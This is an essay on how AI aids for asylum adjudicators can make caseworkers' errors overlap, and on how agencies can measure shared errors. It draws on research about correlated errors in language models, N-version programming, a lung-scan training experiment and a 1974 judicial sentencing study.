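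This theorem concerns preferences, which have no correct answer, so it applies better to the emphasis and wording of a decision letter than to whether an arrest took place. Still, a caseworker short of time faces the same trade-off between accepting a slightly wrong summary and rewriting it. Castro and colleagues also find that any bias in the AI's output will influence what users produce, even when they try to correct it.

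### Counting the same evidence twice

An adjudicator who reads everything carefully can still err by treating the aid as a second opinion when it draws on the same evidence. Suppose a caseworker notices at an interview that a claimant gave two different dates for an arrest. The aid's summary also mentions the two dates, and the caseworker takes this as confirmation, although the summary is based on the same few sentences the caseworker had already noticed.

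Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, a person and an AI each see some of the available clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person correctly judges how reliable each source is but wrongly treats them as independent. Let t₀ be the precision of the person's background knowledge (precision is one divided by variance), t_H the precision of their own evidence, t_A that of the AI's, and T the sum of all three. The expected squared error is then:

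1/T + 2λt_A/T²

A person without the AI has an expected error of 1/(t₀ + t_H), which is 0.5 if t₀ and t_H are both 1. A weak AI with t_A = 0.5 lowers the error to 0.4 if its information doesn't overlap with the person's, but raises it to 0.528 if the overlap is 80 per cent. The AI always helps when less than half its information overlaps with the person's. When more than half overlaps, it makes decisions worse unless it is strong enough to make up for the double counting.

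A summary of an interview the caseworker conducted has an overlap close to 100 per cent, because everything accurate in it comes from the interview. A search tool that describes an unfamiliar country may have hardly any overlap. By this reasoning, the search tool is more likely to improve a careful caseworker's judgment, while a summary mainly saves time. The model has only one decision-maker, but if several caseworkers read the same transcript and summary, they may all make the same mistake of giving the two dates too much weight.

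### Is it worse to fail the same people every time?

If one employer rejects someone for a bad reason, that person can apply to another. But if every employer uses the same software, they may all reject that person for the same bad reason. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to shared algorithms because these can systematically exclude people in this way. In later work, Creel argues that the people excluded could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people.

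Hedden and Raghavan reply that using more algorithms doesn't create more jobs. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether employers share one algorithm or use ninety, though not the same ten people.

Their reply is persuasive for first decisions on asylum. Suppose caseworkers who share an aid wrongly refuse 20 of 100 deserving claimants, and that without the aid they would have wrongly refused 20 others through separate misjudgments. Those 20 others would have just as strong a complaint, because each needed protection and was refused it for a bad reason. The fact that another caseworker would have decided differently doesn't weaken that complaint.

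The reply is weaker once claimants can appeal. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when people need only score above a fixed threshold, rather than compete for a fixed number of places, more of them succeed if decision-makers use different algorithms. Asylum has a threshold of this kind. If all 20 appeal to judges who independently get 20 per cent of such cases wrong, 16 win and 4 lose. If the judges instead rely on the same faulty summaries and repeat every mistake, all 20 lose. Where the government can appeal against grants, independent review also catches more wrongful grants. An appeal is therefore more likely to correct scattered errors than shared ones, although both wrong people equally.

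One advantage of shared errors is that an agency can trace them to a single cause and reopen all the affected cases. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about discrimination in hiring, which may be easier to detect and remove when every employer uses the same algorithm. But the agency would have to look for the error, and it has little reason to when its adjudicators mostly agree.

Creel would rather have firms add some randomness to their screening. Refusing asylum at random would be indefensible, but an agency could randomly assign cases to AI aids from different vendors. That would help if the vendors' models made different mistakes.

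### Do several vendors' models help?

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

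The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, whereas random rankings would have left out 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't measure error alone.

A panel of models whose errors are correlated counts for fewer independent votes than it has members. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of r, the voters count for n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. The three aided adjudicators, with a correlation of 0.5, count for 1.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they counted for about 2.2 votes, and adding more models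 with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the models came from different companies.

Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, it was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But choosing models this way doesn't necessarily reduce the number of mistakes they share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 models by applying simple classifiers to each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier,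 that share rose slightly.

If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is r, both accept the same false claim p² + r × p(1 − p) of the time. With p at 20 per cent, cutting r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this rate from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping r at 0.36 but cutting p to 15 per cent lowers it to 6.8 per cent. An agency choosing a second model should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

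In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only about 2 per cent. Voting among the models could not have produced a correct answer to any of those 17 problems. The 5.2 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on so few failures.

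Forecasting is closer to asylum decisions, because an adjudicator has to judge what might happen to someone who returns home. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The study found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, though it had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

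These correlations may partly reflect how hard the questions were. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and adjusted for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they inferred difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a hard question. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Whether the models share a blind spot or the question is hard matters to a claimant whom every model gets wrong only if people would have done better.

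In the reliance model, using several vendors reduces the error that adjudicators share. Suppose three adjudicators each use a different vendor's aid, again with w = 0.5, and the aids' errors have a correlation of 0.35, roughly what these studies found across families. The variance of the adjudicators' average error is then 0.23, compared with 0.33 if they all use one aid. Adjudicators with different aids also disagree more, with a mean squared difference of 0.83 instead of 0.5, so an agency that judged the aids by consistency would choose the single vendor. The gain also depends on the aids' sources. If all three aids search the same outdated country note, its mistakes will reach every adjudicator.

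## How are shared errors measured when the right answers are known?

In the 1980s, engineers hoped that using several versions of a program would make software more reliable, as agencies now hope to gain reliability by using several vendors' models. In their method, N-version programming, separate teams wrote a program from the same specification, and the engineers ran all the versions together and accepted the majority's answer. The predicted gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. In two earlier experiments, researchers had counted the output as correct whenever the versions agreed, so they would have missed any mistake the versions shared.

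In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

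Six versions never failed, and the rest succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. More than one programmer forgot, for example, that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, since they appeared at both universities.

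Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes isolated mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. They limited their conclusion to this one small program and accepted that N-version programming might still work, though less well than the theory predicted. When supporters of the method attacked the study, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method has returned now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

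An agency can test adjudicators the same way, by giving several of them the same files with known answers and recording which files each adjudicator gets wrong.

### Two adjudicators, before and after an AI aid

Suppose two adjudicators decide 100 test files without an AI aid, and then another 100, equally difficult, with one.

| Per 100 files | Before the aid | After the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 82 |
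| Only the first wrong | 16 | 3 |
| Only the second wrong | 16 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Each adjudicator's error rate | 20% | 15% |

Before the aid is introduced, each adjudicator is wrong in 20 per cent of files and their errors are independent, so both are wrong in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). With the aid, each adjudicator's error rate falls to 15 per cent, but the rate at which both are wrong triples to 12 per cent. The chance that the second adjudicator repeats a mistake by the first rises from 20 per cent (4 in 20) to 80 per cent (12 in 15), so a second adjudicator who is there to catch the first one's errors catches a much smaller share of them.

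The adjudicators also agree on 94 files instead of 68. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses an identity that connects these figures:

average error rate = both-wrong rate + half the disagreement rate

When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so each disagreement adds an average of half an error per person. The average error rate is therefore the joint error rate plus half the disagreement rate, which was 4 + 16 = 20 per cent before the aid and 12 + 3 = 15 per cent afterwards. The average fell even though joint errors rose, because the aid removed so much disagreement.

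The both-wrong rate can be high because adjudicators share errors or because each of them errs often. Two adjudicators who each err independently in 35 per cent of cases are both wrong in about 12 per cent, the same rate as two who use the aid. The usual correction is to subtract the rate expected by chance. Adjudicators using the aid each err in 15 per cent of cases, so chance alone would make both wrong in 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 per cent, which leaves an excess of 9.75 percentage points. Bommasani and colleagues measure outcome homogenisation by dividing the observed rate by the expected one, which here gives 5.3.

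An excess of shared errors over chance doesn't prove that the aid caused them, because some files are harder than others. Suppose half the files are easy, with an error rate of 5 per cent, and half are hard, with a rate of 35 per cent. Two adjudicators who work independently and share no aid will each err in 20 per cent of cases, but both will be wrong in 6.25 per cent, rather than the 4 per cent expected by chance. The agency should have an unaided panel decide the same files as the aided adjudicators. Any excess that the panel also shows comes from the files, or from training and beliefs that the adjudicators already had in common.

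### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement between two people, corrected for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to whether each answer was correct and called the result error consistency:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The observed share is the proportion of files on which both adjudicators are right or both are wrong. The expected share is the proportion there would be if two adjudicators with the same error rates erred independently. With the aid, the observed share is 0.94 and the expected share is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.76. Before the aid, both shares were 0.68 and kappa was zero.

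Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive reading of kappa. If two people are equally accurate, it is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap, with the rest decided independently. The aided adjudicators overlap as much as if the second had copied the first in 76 files out of 100. Relying on the same summary would have the same effect without either copying the other.

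Kappa must be calculated from whether each decision was correct, because kappa on the decisions themselves would measure only agreement. Even then, unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. The fault involving the straight line made one of Knight and Leveson's programs fail 231 times and another only 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Counting only those failures, kappa is about 0.28, although the overlap could not have been greater. If one adjudicator never errs, kappa is zero however accurate the other is. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition programs shared many errors with one another but few with people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes some of the low overlap between programs and people to their large difference in accuracy.

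Differences in leniency lower kappa too. Suppose 50 of 100 claims deserve asylum, and two adjudicators rank all the claims correctly. The first grants only the strongest 30 and the second grants the strongest 70. Each makes 20 mistakes, but never on the same claim, so kappa is −0.25 even though they read the evidence identically. If an aid led the second adjudicator to grant only the strongest 30 as well, each would still make 20 mistakes, but kappa would rise to 1 even though only the second adjudicator's threshold for granting asylum had changed.

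Kappa can also rise when an aid reduces both individual and shared errors. If two adjudicators' error rates each fell from 20 to 2 per cent, and both made the same remaining mistakes, kappa would rise from 0 to 1 while the both-wrong rate fell from 4 to 2 per cent. An agency should therefore report kappa with its margin of error and alongside the both-wrong rate. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 test items, the 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide.

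### Panels of three or more

A majority of three is wrong when at least two members are wrong. Let D be the average rate at which two members are both wrong, and F the rate at which all three are. Adding up the both-wrong rates of the three possible pairs gives 3D, which counts each file that defeats exactly two members once and each file that defeats all three members three times. Subtracting the surplus gives:

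majority's error rate = 3D − 2F

Without the aid, if three independent adjudicators each err in 20 per cent of cases, any two are both wrong in 4 per cent (D), all three are wrong in 0.8 per cent (F), and the majority is wrong in 10.4 per cent. With the aid, suppose every pair in the panel shares errors as the two adjudicators did, so that D is 12 per cent. If all three members are wrong on the same 12 files in 100, the majority is wrong in 12 per cent of cases. If all three are wrong on only nine files and each pair shares three more errors, the majority is wrong in 18 per cent, which is worse than one member deciding alone. In both cases the panel is less accurate than it was without the aid, although every member is more accurate. The pairwise statistics are the same in both cases, so they can't show how much accuracy the panel has lost.

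The dependence penalty is the accuracy a majority vote would have if the members' errors were independent, minus its actual accuracy. If each member erred independently in 15 per cent of cases, the majority would err in 6.1 per cent, so the aided panel's penalty is between 5.9 and 11.9 percentage points. Kohli calculated a similar gap for the panel of nine language models. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, but it was right 72 per cent of the time, barely better than the panel's best member. In Kim's tests, majority voting beat the best member in fewer than one in ten trios of models, although in every trio another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong.

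A penalty of zero doesn't prove independence. If three adjudicators share all their mistakes and each errs in a proportion e of cases, the penalty is e(1 − e)(1 − 2e). It peaks at 9.6 percentage points when e is about 21 per cent and falls to zero when e is 50 per cent, because a majority of independent adjudicators would then do no better than one of them.

The effective number of independent judgments is the number m of independent votes whose average has the same variance as the average of n votes with correlation r. The average of m independent votes has 1/m times the variance of a single vote, and the average of n correlated votes has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that variance, so m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). For two people with the same error rate, r equals kappa, so the two aided adjudicators count for 2 ÷ 1.76, or about 1.1 independent judgments, and a panel of three counts for about 1.2.

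This number measures how much evidence the additional votes provide, not how accurate each vote is. Three adjudicators who share all their mistakes count as one judgment, but if they err in only 2 per cent of cases, they are much more accurate than the three independent adjudicators whose majority errs in 10.4 per cent.

The effective number of judges also affects how precisely a test measures an aid's effect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language models compared pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. That correlation made the variance of their average vote 2.85 times what it would have been if they were independent. If ten adjudicators with the same correlation each decided 100 files, an agency that treated the results as 1,000 independent observations would report a margin of error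 about 40 per cent too small.

### Medical novices reading lung scans

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in two field experiments with 576 medical novices at a large teaching hospital in China. The novices learned to tell whether growths on lung scans were cancerous. The right answers came from laboratory examination after surgery or, for benign growths, from three years of follow-up without significant change.

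The first experiment randomly assigned 336 novices to have an AI aid during training, during the task, during both or not at all. All attended a lecture and a workshop on ten cases, then judged 30 scans, half of them malignant. The aid outlined the growth, listed its features and estimated the chance of cancer. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

In the second experiment, 240 other novices formed three groups. One group had no AI, one had AI only for the first 15 scans, and one trained with a reduced version that gave only the outline and the probability. The researchers compared the groups on the last 15 scans, which everyone judged unaided.

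The researchers calculated the penalty by taking the majority answer of every possible trio within each group. The novices had answered separately and never met as panels.

The researchers also calculated a common-error index. For each scan that a novice got wrong, they counted how many others in the group made the same mistake, then averaged these counts to get the novice's score. If a novice got two scans wrong, and 40 others made the same mistake on one and 20 on the other, the novice's score is 30. The group's index is the average score of everyone who made at least one mistake. The last column of the table gives roughly what the index would be if errors were independent and all scans were equally difficult.

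| When novices had the AI aid | Accuracy | Majority of three | Dependence penalty (points) | Common-error index | Index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | | |
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 5.1 | 47.1 | 26.7 |
| During the task | 75.5% | 82.6% | 2.3 | 25.7 | 20.3 |
| During training | 71.0% | 73.3% | 6.4 | 41.3 | 24.1 |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 2.0 | 21.2 | 15.5 |
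| **Second experiment** | | | | | |
| Never | 77.8% | 82.1% | 5.2 | 31.9 | 17.5 |
| During the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 2.6 | 18.4 | 9.7 |
| During training, reduced version | 82.4% | 86.1% | 5.8 | 29.4 | 13.9 |

Using the aid during the task made individual novices more accurate. It also brought the majority's accuracy closer to what it would have been if their errors had been independent. The opposite happened to the two adjudicators in the example. Novices who had the aid only during the task rejected the AI's answer 67 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 23 per cent of the time when it was right. They made about 5.7 mistakes each by rejecting good advice and 1.7 by following bad advice, so following the AI's errors accounted for less than a quarter of the total.

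He and colleagues point out that the scan stayed fully visible beside the AI's estimate, and that the novices could compete for prizes. A caseworker who reads a summary instead of the transcript doesn't have the original in view. The result is good evidence that an aid needn't lead people to make the same errors, but it probably applies better to a recommendation shown beside the full file than to a summary.

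Novices who had the aid only during the task were more accurate overall than novices without AI because they raised far fewer false alarms, but they found fewer of the cancers (70.6 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent). Majority voting didn't solve this problem, as the share of cancers that trios missed rose from 17.5 to 21.6 per cent. An asylum aid could likewise improve overall accuracy and reduce the dependence penalty while adjudicators refused more people who needed protection. Agencies should therefore calculate each of these statistics separately for claims that deserve asylum and claims that don't.

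The common-error index falls partly because errors become rarer. In a group of 84 novices, each has 83 colleagues, so if errors are independent, the expected number of colleagues who miss any given scan is about 83 times the error rate. When the aid lowered the error rate from 32.2 to 24.5 per cent, this expected number fell by about 6. The index fell by 21, so most of the drop reflects a reduction in overlap beyond what fewer errors would produce.

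The second experiment is harder to interpret because whether the AI made novices' errors less alike depends on whether one subtracts chance from the index or divides the index by it. Among novices who had used the AI for the first 15 scans, the index was 13.5 points lower than in the group without AI, but the chance value was also 7.8 points lower. Their excess over chance was therefore smaller (about 9 points, compared with 14), while their ratio to chance was slightly higher (1.9, compared with 1.8). Their benefit from the AI is much clearer. After losing access to it, they were ten percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and found more of the cancers.

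In the first experiment, using AI only in training lowered the index from 47.1 to 41.3 but raised the penalty from 5.1 to 6.4 points. The majority's accuracy improved by 2.8 points, but it would have improved by 4.1 if errors had been independent. The higher penalty therefore means that the panel gained less than it could have, not that it became less accurate. The penalty was also slightly higher after training with the reduced version, so people who learn from the same AI-labelled examples may come to make some of the same mistakes.

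Even without AI, the index was far above its chance value. The scans ranged from easy to hard by design, and everyone had attended the same lecture. If He and colleagues had tested only novices who used the aid, they might have blamed the aid for overlap that existed without it.

### Which asylum files have a right answer?

Asylum has no test that can confirm a decision the way a pathology laboratory can confirm a diagnosis. Herlihy, Evans Cameron and Turner (2023) explain in *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination* that documents are hard to authenticate and mistreatment may leave no physical traces.

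An answer key written by experienced adjudicators would be a poor substitute, because it would contain their shared mistakes. In British, Australian and Finnish decisions, adjudicators assume that discrepancies in an account suggest fabrication. But Herlihy and colleagues cite a study in which researchers interviewed refugees twice, when they had no asylum claim to win, and found that 32 per cent of the details changed. If the key's writers shared the adjudicators' assumption, an adjudicator who correctly allowed for such changes would be marked wrong.

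Past outcomes have a different weakness. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that a case might have ended differently if an appeal or settlement had, or had not, taken place, and that every method of filling in the missing result relies on assumptions nobody can verify. Using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they showed that the choice of labels significantly changed how a trained model behaved. An agency that scored an aid against final decisions would face the same problem, since a refusal may have gone unappealed only because the claimant had no lawyer.

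Invented files avoid some of these difficulties. For *Explaining Inequality in the Implementation of Asylum Law*, Mascini gave 98 Dutch caseworkers the same fictitious claim by a young Chechen. After reading the interview reports, 13 per cent would have granted asylum, 39 per cent would have refused it and 48 per cent wanted more information. The file was realistic enough that several asked afterwards whether it was genuine. But Mascini deliberately built it around points where the rules leave room for discretion, so the answers measure disagreement rather than error.

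To measure error, an agency would need files whose outcomes depend on questions with definite answers. It could write a transcript in which the claimant describes an arrest on page 31, and ask whether the claimant reported one. It could also include a country note that a later note replaces, or a legal issue that a binding precedent decides. Such files would test for the mistakes that summary and search tools are likely to cause, but would not show whether an adjudicator can tell a true account from a false one.

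To get cases with known answers, researchers can recruit people whose histories they know. For *The provenance of émigrés*, van Veldhuizen, Horselenberg and colleagues (2017) questioned people from Tilburg, Maastricht and Gothenburg about Tilburg. The genuine residents did better, but the differences were modest, and no score separated all of them from all the people pretending to be from Tilburg. In Maastricht University's *Asylum procedure*, van Veldhuizen explains that some residents had never paid attention to parts of their own city, while people who had never been there could prepare online for 20 minutes. Transcripts of such interviews would give an agency files with a known answer to one common question, where the claimant comes from. But someone pretending to be from Tilburg has much less at stake than a refugee.

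The test must also include enough of the aid's mistakes. If a summary tool makes a serious error in 5 per cent of files, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five, too few to show whether adjudicators catch them. The agency could use 50 files with a faulty summary and 50 with a sound one, and weight the results to match normal use. If two adjudicators are both wrong in 60 per cent of the files with faulty summaries and 4 per cent of those with sound ones, the both-wrong rate in normal use would be 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 4, or 6.8 per cent.

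## How can shared errors be found when no right answer is known?

Test files with known answers cover only narrow questions, such as whether a claimant mentioned an arrest. For ordinary asylum claims, an agency has to compare decisions with each other. Two adjudicators who read the same faulty summary will confirm each other's mistake, so a useful comparison must include someone who did not rely on that summary.

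### Aided adjudicators and an unaided panel

The agency can give the same files to adjudicators who have the AI aid and to an unaided panel that works from the full record, with each person deciding alone. This is close to Fischman's ideal comparison, in which two judges hear perfect copies of one case and never confer.

Let q be the chance that an unaided adjudicator is right, and p the chance that an aided one is. Two people agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

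agreement between two unaided adjudicators = q² + (1 − q)²

agreement between an aided and an unaided adjudicator = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives q(p − q) − (1 − q)(p − q), which simplifies to:

(p − q)(2q − 1)

If unaided adjudicators are right more than half the time, 2q − 1 is positive. In that case, if aided adjudicators agree with the panel more often than its members agree with one another, the aid has improved accuracy.

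| | Aid improves decisions | Aid worsens decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (q) | 80% | 80% |
| Aided accuracy (p) | 90% | 70% |
| Agreement between two aided adjudicators | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement between two unaided adjudicators | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement between an aided and an unaided adjudicator | 74% | 62% |

An agency that compared its aided adjudicators only with one another would find 95 per cent agreement in both cases. The panel makes it possible to distinguish the two cases, even though nobody knows which decisions are right.

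The agency can also estimate the panel's accuracy from its 68 per cent agreement, as q = ½(1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) = 0.8. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used the same method on 290 American criminal trials in which the judge recorded the verdict they would have given. Judge and jury agreed in 77 per cent of cases, which implies that juries were right 87 per cent of the time. The same agreement would arise if both were right only 13 per cent of the time, and Spencer simply takes the higher figure.

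Even 87 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the jury's accuracy. Judge and jury hear the same evidence and live in the same community, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If shared mistakes raise their agreement by 11.5 percentage points, the estimate drops to 78 per cent.

The test needs a lot of decisions. Suppose two unaided adjudicators and one aided adjudicator decide each file. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the six-point gaps in the table, the agency would need about 400 files if the aid improves decisions and 650 if it worsens them. It would need more if only a few adjudicators took part, because one person's habits affect all of that person's decisions. The test decisions don't bind anyone, but they make other claimants wait longer and expose confidential testimony to more officials.

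### When the panel makes the same mistakes

Errors are rarely independent across a whole caseload, because some files mislead almost everyone. But the formula still holds for each file separately if the adjudicators don't confer. The overall gap in agreement is then the average of (p − q)(2q − 1) over all the files, where p and q are now the chances of a right decision on each file.

On a file that most of the panel gets wrong, 2q − 1 is negative, so an aid that repeats the panel's mistake increases agreement and one that corrects the mistake reduces it. Suppose 20 of 100 files concern religious converts, whom most unaided adjudicators wrongly disbelieve. The agency trained its aid on past decisions, and everyone who uses it refuses all the converts.

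| | 20 converts | 80 others | All 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 30% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Aided accuracy | 0% | 95% | 76% |
| Agreement between two unaided adjudicators | 58% | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Agreement between an aided and an unaided adjudicator | 70% | 88.3% | 84.6% |

Aided adjudicators agree with the panel four percentage points more often than its members agree with one another. If the agency assumed that errors were independent, it would conclude that the aid had raised accuracy from 89 to 94 per cent, when accuracy had actually fallen from 80 to 76 per cent.

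Hard files cause the same problem even when no one is prejudiced. If an aid raises accuracy on a group of files from 30 to 70 per cent, agreement with the panel on those files drops by 16 points. If the panel is evenly split on a file, the test can't detect any effect of the aid. And if aided and unaided adjudicators are both right only 30 per cent of the time, the gap is zero, so the test misses their many shared errors.

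How often people and language models make the same errors is an empirical question. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a comparison on 2,133 medical vignettes in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. But they note that tumours which radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are hard for AI too.

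Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals use cases with a settled diagnosis to measure how often a model and a doctor are wrong on the same cases before adopting the model. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8 per cent, only the model in 6 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71 per cent. An asylum agency could do this with its test files, but showing that overlap is low takes a very large sample. If a hospital rejected any model whose shared errors exceeded 1.2 times the chance level, a model with independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of those with 20,000.

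The order of work also mattered in one trial that Amoei and colleagues describe. A model that answered after the doctor repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first. An agency should therefore not show the adjudicator's notes to the aid, or the aid's output to the panel. It should also choose files from interviews that officers conducted without the aid, because a search tool can affect which questions they ask.

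Reviewers should re-examine the files on which aided and unaided adjudicators disagree, because one side must be wrong if the claim has a single right answer. With more time, a country expert or a second interview, they could often establish which. They should also examine a random sample of the files on which everyone agreed, since those could contain shared errors like the convert problem. Reviewers from outside the agency, such as refugee lawyers or foreign adjudicators, would be less likely to share its habits, though they would have their own.

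### Fifty judges and thirty paper cases

American judges ran a large exercise of this kind on themselves in 1974, reported in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974). Fifty federal trial judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont each received about thirty reports on convicted defendants, five a week. Together they returned 1,442 sentences, and each judge passed about as many as in half a year of ordinary work. Twenty of the reports came from real files, with names and other identifying details changed. Judges did not receive the files of defendants they had sentenced.

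In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether to imprison the defendant. In an extortion case, sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years. Few judges were consistently harsh or lenient, so most of the disagreement was pattern noise. For example, one judge whose average severity was close to the middle gave the second most severe sentence in one case and the least severe in another.

Judges may treat a defendant described on paper differently from a real one. These judges never saw the defendant, and nobody went to prison as a result of their decisions. A few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests some carelessness. Partridge and Eldridge argued that a defendant's manner would probably move many judges in the same direction, without narrowing the gap between harsh and lenient ones. They accepted that the lack of consequences might exaggerate disagreement. But the judges disagreed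 about as much in eight cases involving familiar offences, even among judges with more than five years' experience. Norris, whose two-judge method uses real decisions, mentions the same worry about hypothetical cases but considers the results informative.

The objection is weaker for a test of an AI aid, because the agency compares two groups that both decide on paper. If paper files make everyone slightly careless, much of the effect cancels out, unless carelessness makes people rely more on the aid. Asylum adjudicators also judge credibility partly by how a person answers questions, which a transcript conveys poorly.

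### Randomising the version of the aid

Partridge and Eldridge prepared two versions of each of their last ten cases and randomly assigned half the judges to each version. In two of these cases, only one version included a recommended sentence from an invented probation officer. The recommendation made no statistically significant difference, but with so few judges, a difference had to reach about 40 percentage points to be significant. In both cases the recommendation also matched the median sentence of the judges who hadn't seen it, so the experiment could not show whether judges would have followed a bad one.

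An agency can randomise the aid in the same way, by varying the model, the prompt or the summary that accompanies each file. If several adjudicators decide each file, the agency can compare pairs who saw the same version with pairs who saw different ones. In the reliance model, the average squared difference between two people's judgments was 0.5 with the same aid and 0.83 with different ones. Around 40 per cent of the disagreement between people using different versions would therefore come from the difference in version. They still agree more than they would without the aid, but the outcome of a case now depends less on which adjudicator decides it and partly on which software that adjudicator uses.

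The agency can also learn from live cases, although only one adjudicator decides each. Suppose it assigns 1,000 claims at random to each of two prompts, and adjudicators grant 42 per cent of claims with one prompt and 36 per cent with the other. Chance would seldom produce a gap this large, so at least 6 in every 100 claimants would have received a different answer with the other prompt. If every claim has one right answer, the average error rate across the two prompts must be at least 3 per cent.

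A live test puts claimants at risk, because their outcomes depend on a random choice of prompt. An agency should first try new versions of the prompt on closed files, and randomise live claims only between versions when it has no reason to think one is better than another. If one version then proves worse, the agency should reopen the claims that were refused using it.

The design can't detect a mistake that every version contains. If all the versions omit the same arrest or search the same outdated country note, pairs with different versions will agree as often as pairs with the same one. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove more generally, in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, that however many models and prompts a researcher tries, the models' yes-or-no answers alone are compatible with any true share of yeses from 0 to 100 per cent. This is because the models might give the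 same mixture of answers whether the truth is yes or no, in which case their answers carry no information about it.

They also recommend keeping the full grid of answers, not just a count of votes. Suppose two models each answer under two prompts, and two of the four answers are "refuse". One model may have refused under both prompts, or one prompt may have led both models to refuse. The vote is 2–2 either way, but the agency would need to replace the model in the first case and rewrite the prompt in the second.

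### Planting errors in test files

Even when nobody knows whether a claimant deserves asylum, an agency can create a known mistake by editing the aid's output. It takes a transcript in which a claimant describes an arrest, removes the arrest from the summary and asks adjudicators to list the claimant's encounters with the police. Other adjudicators receive the complete summary, and an unaided panel reads only the transcript.

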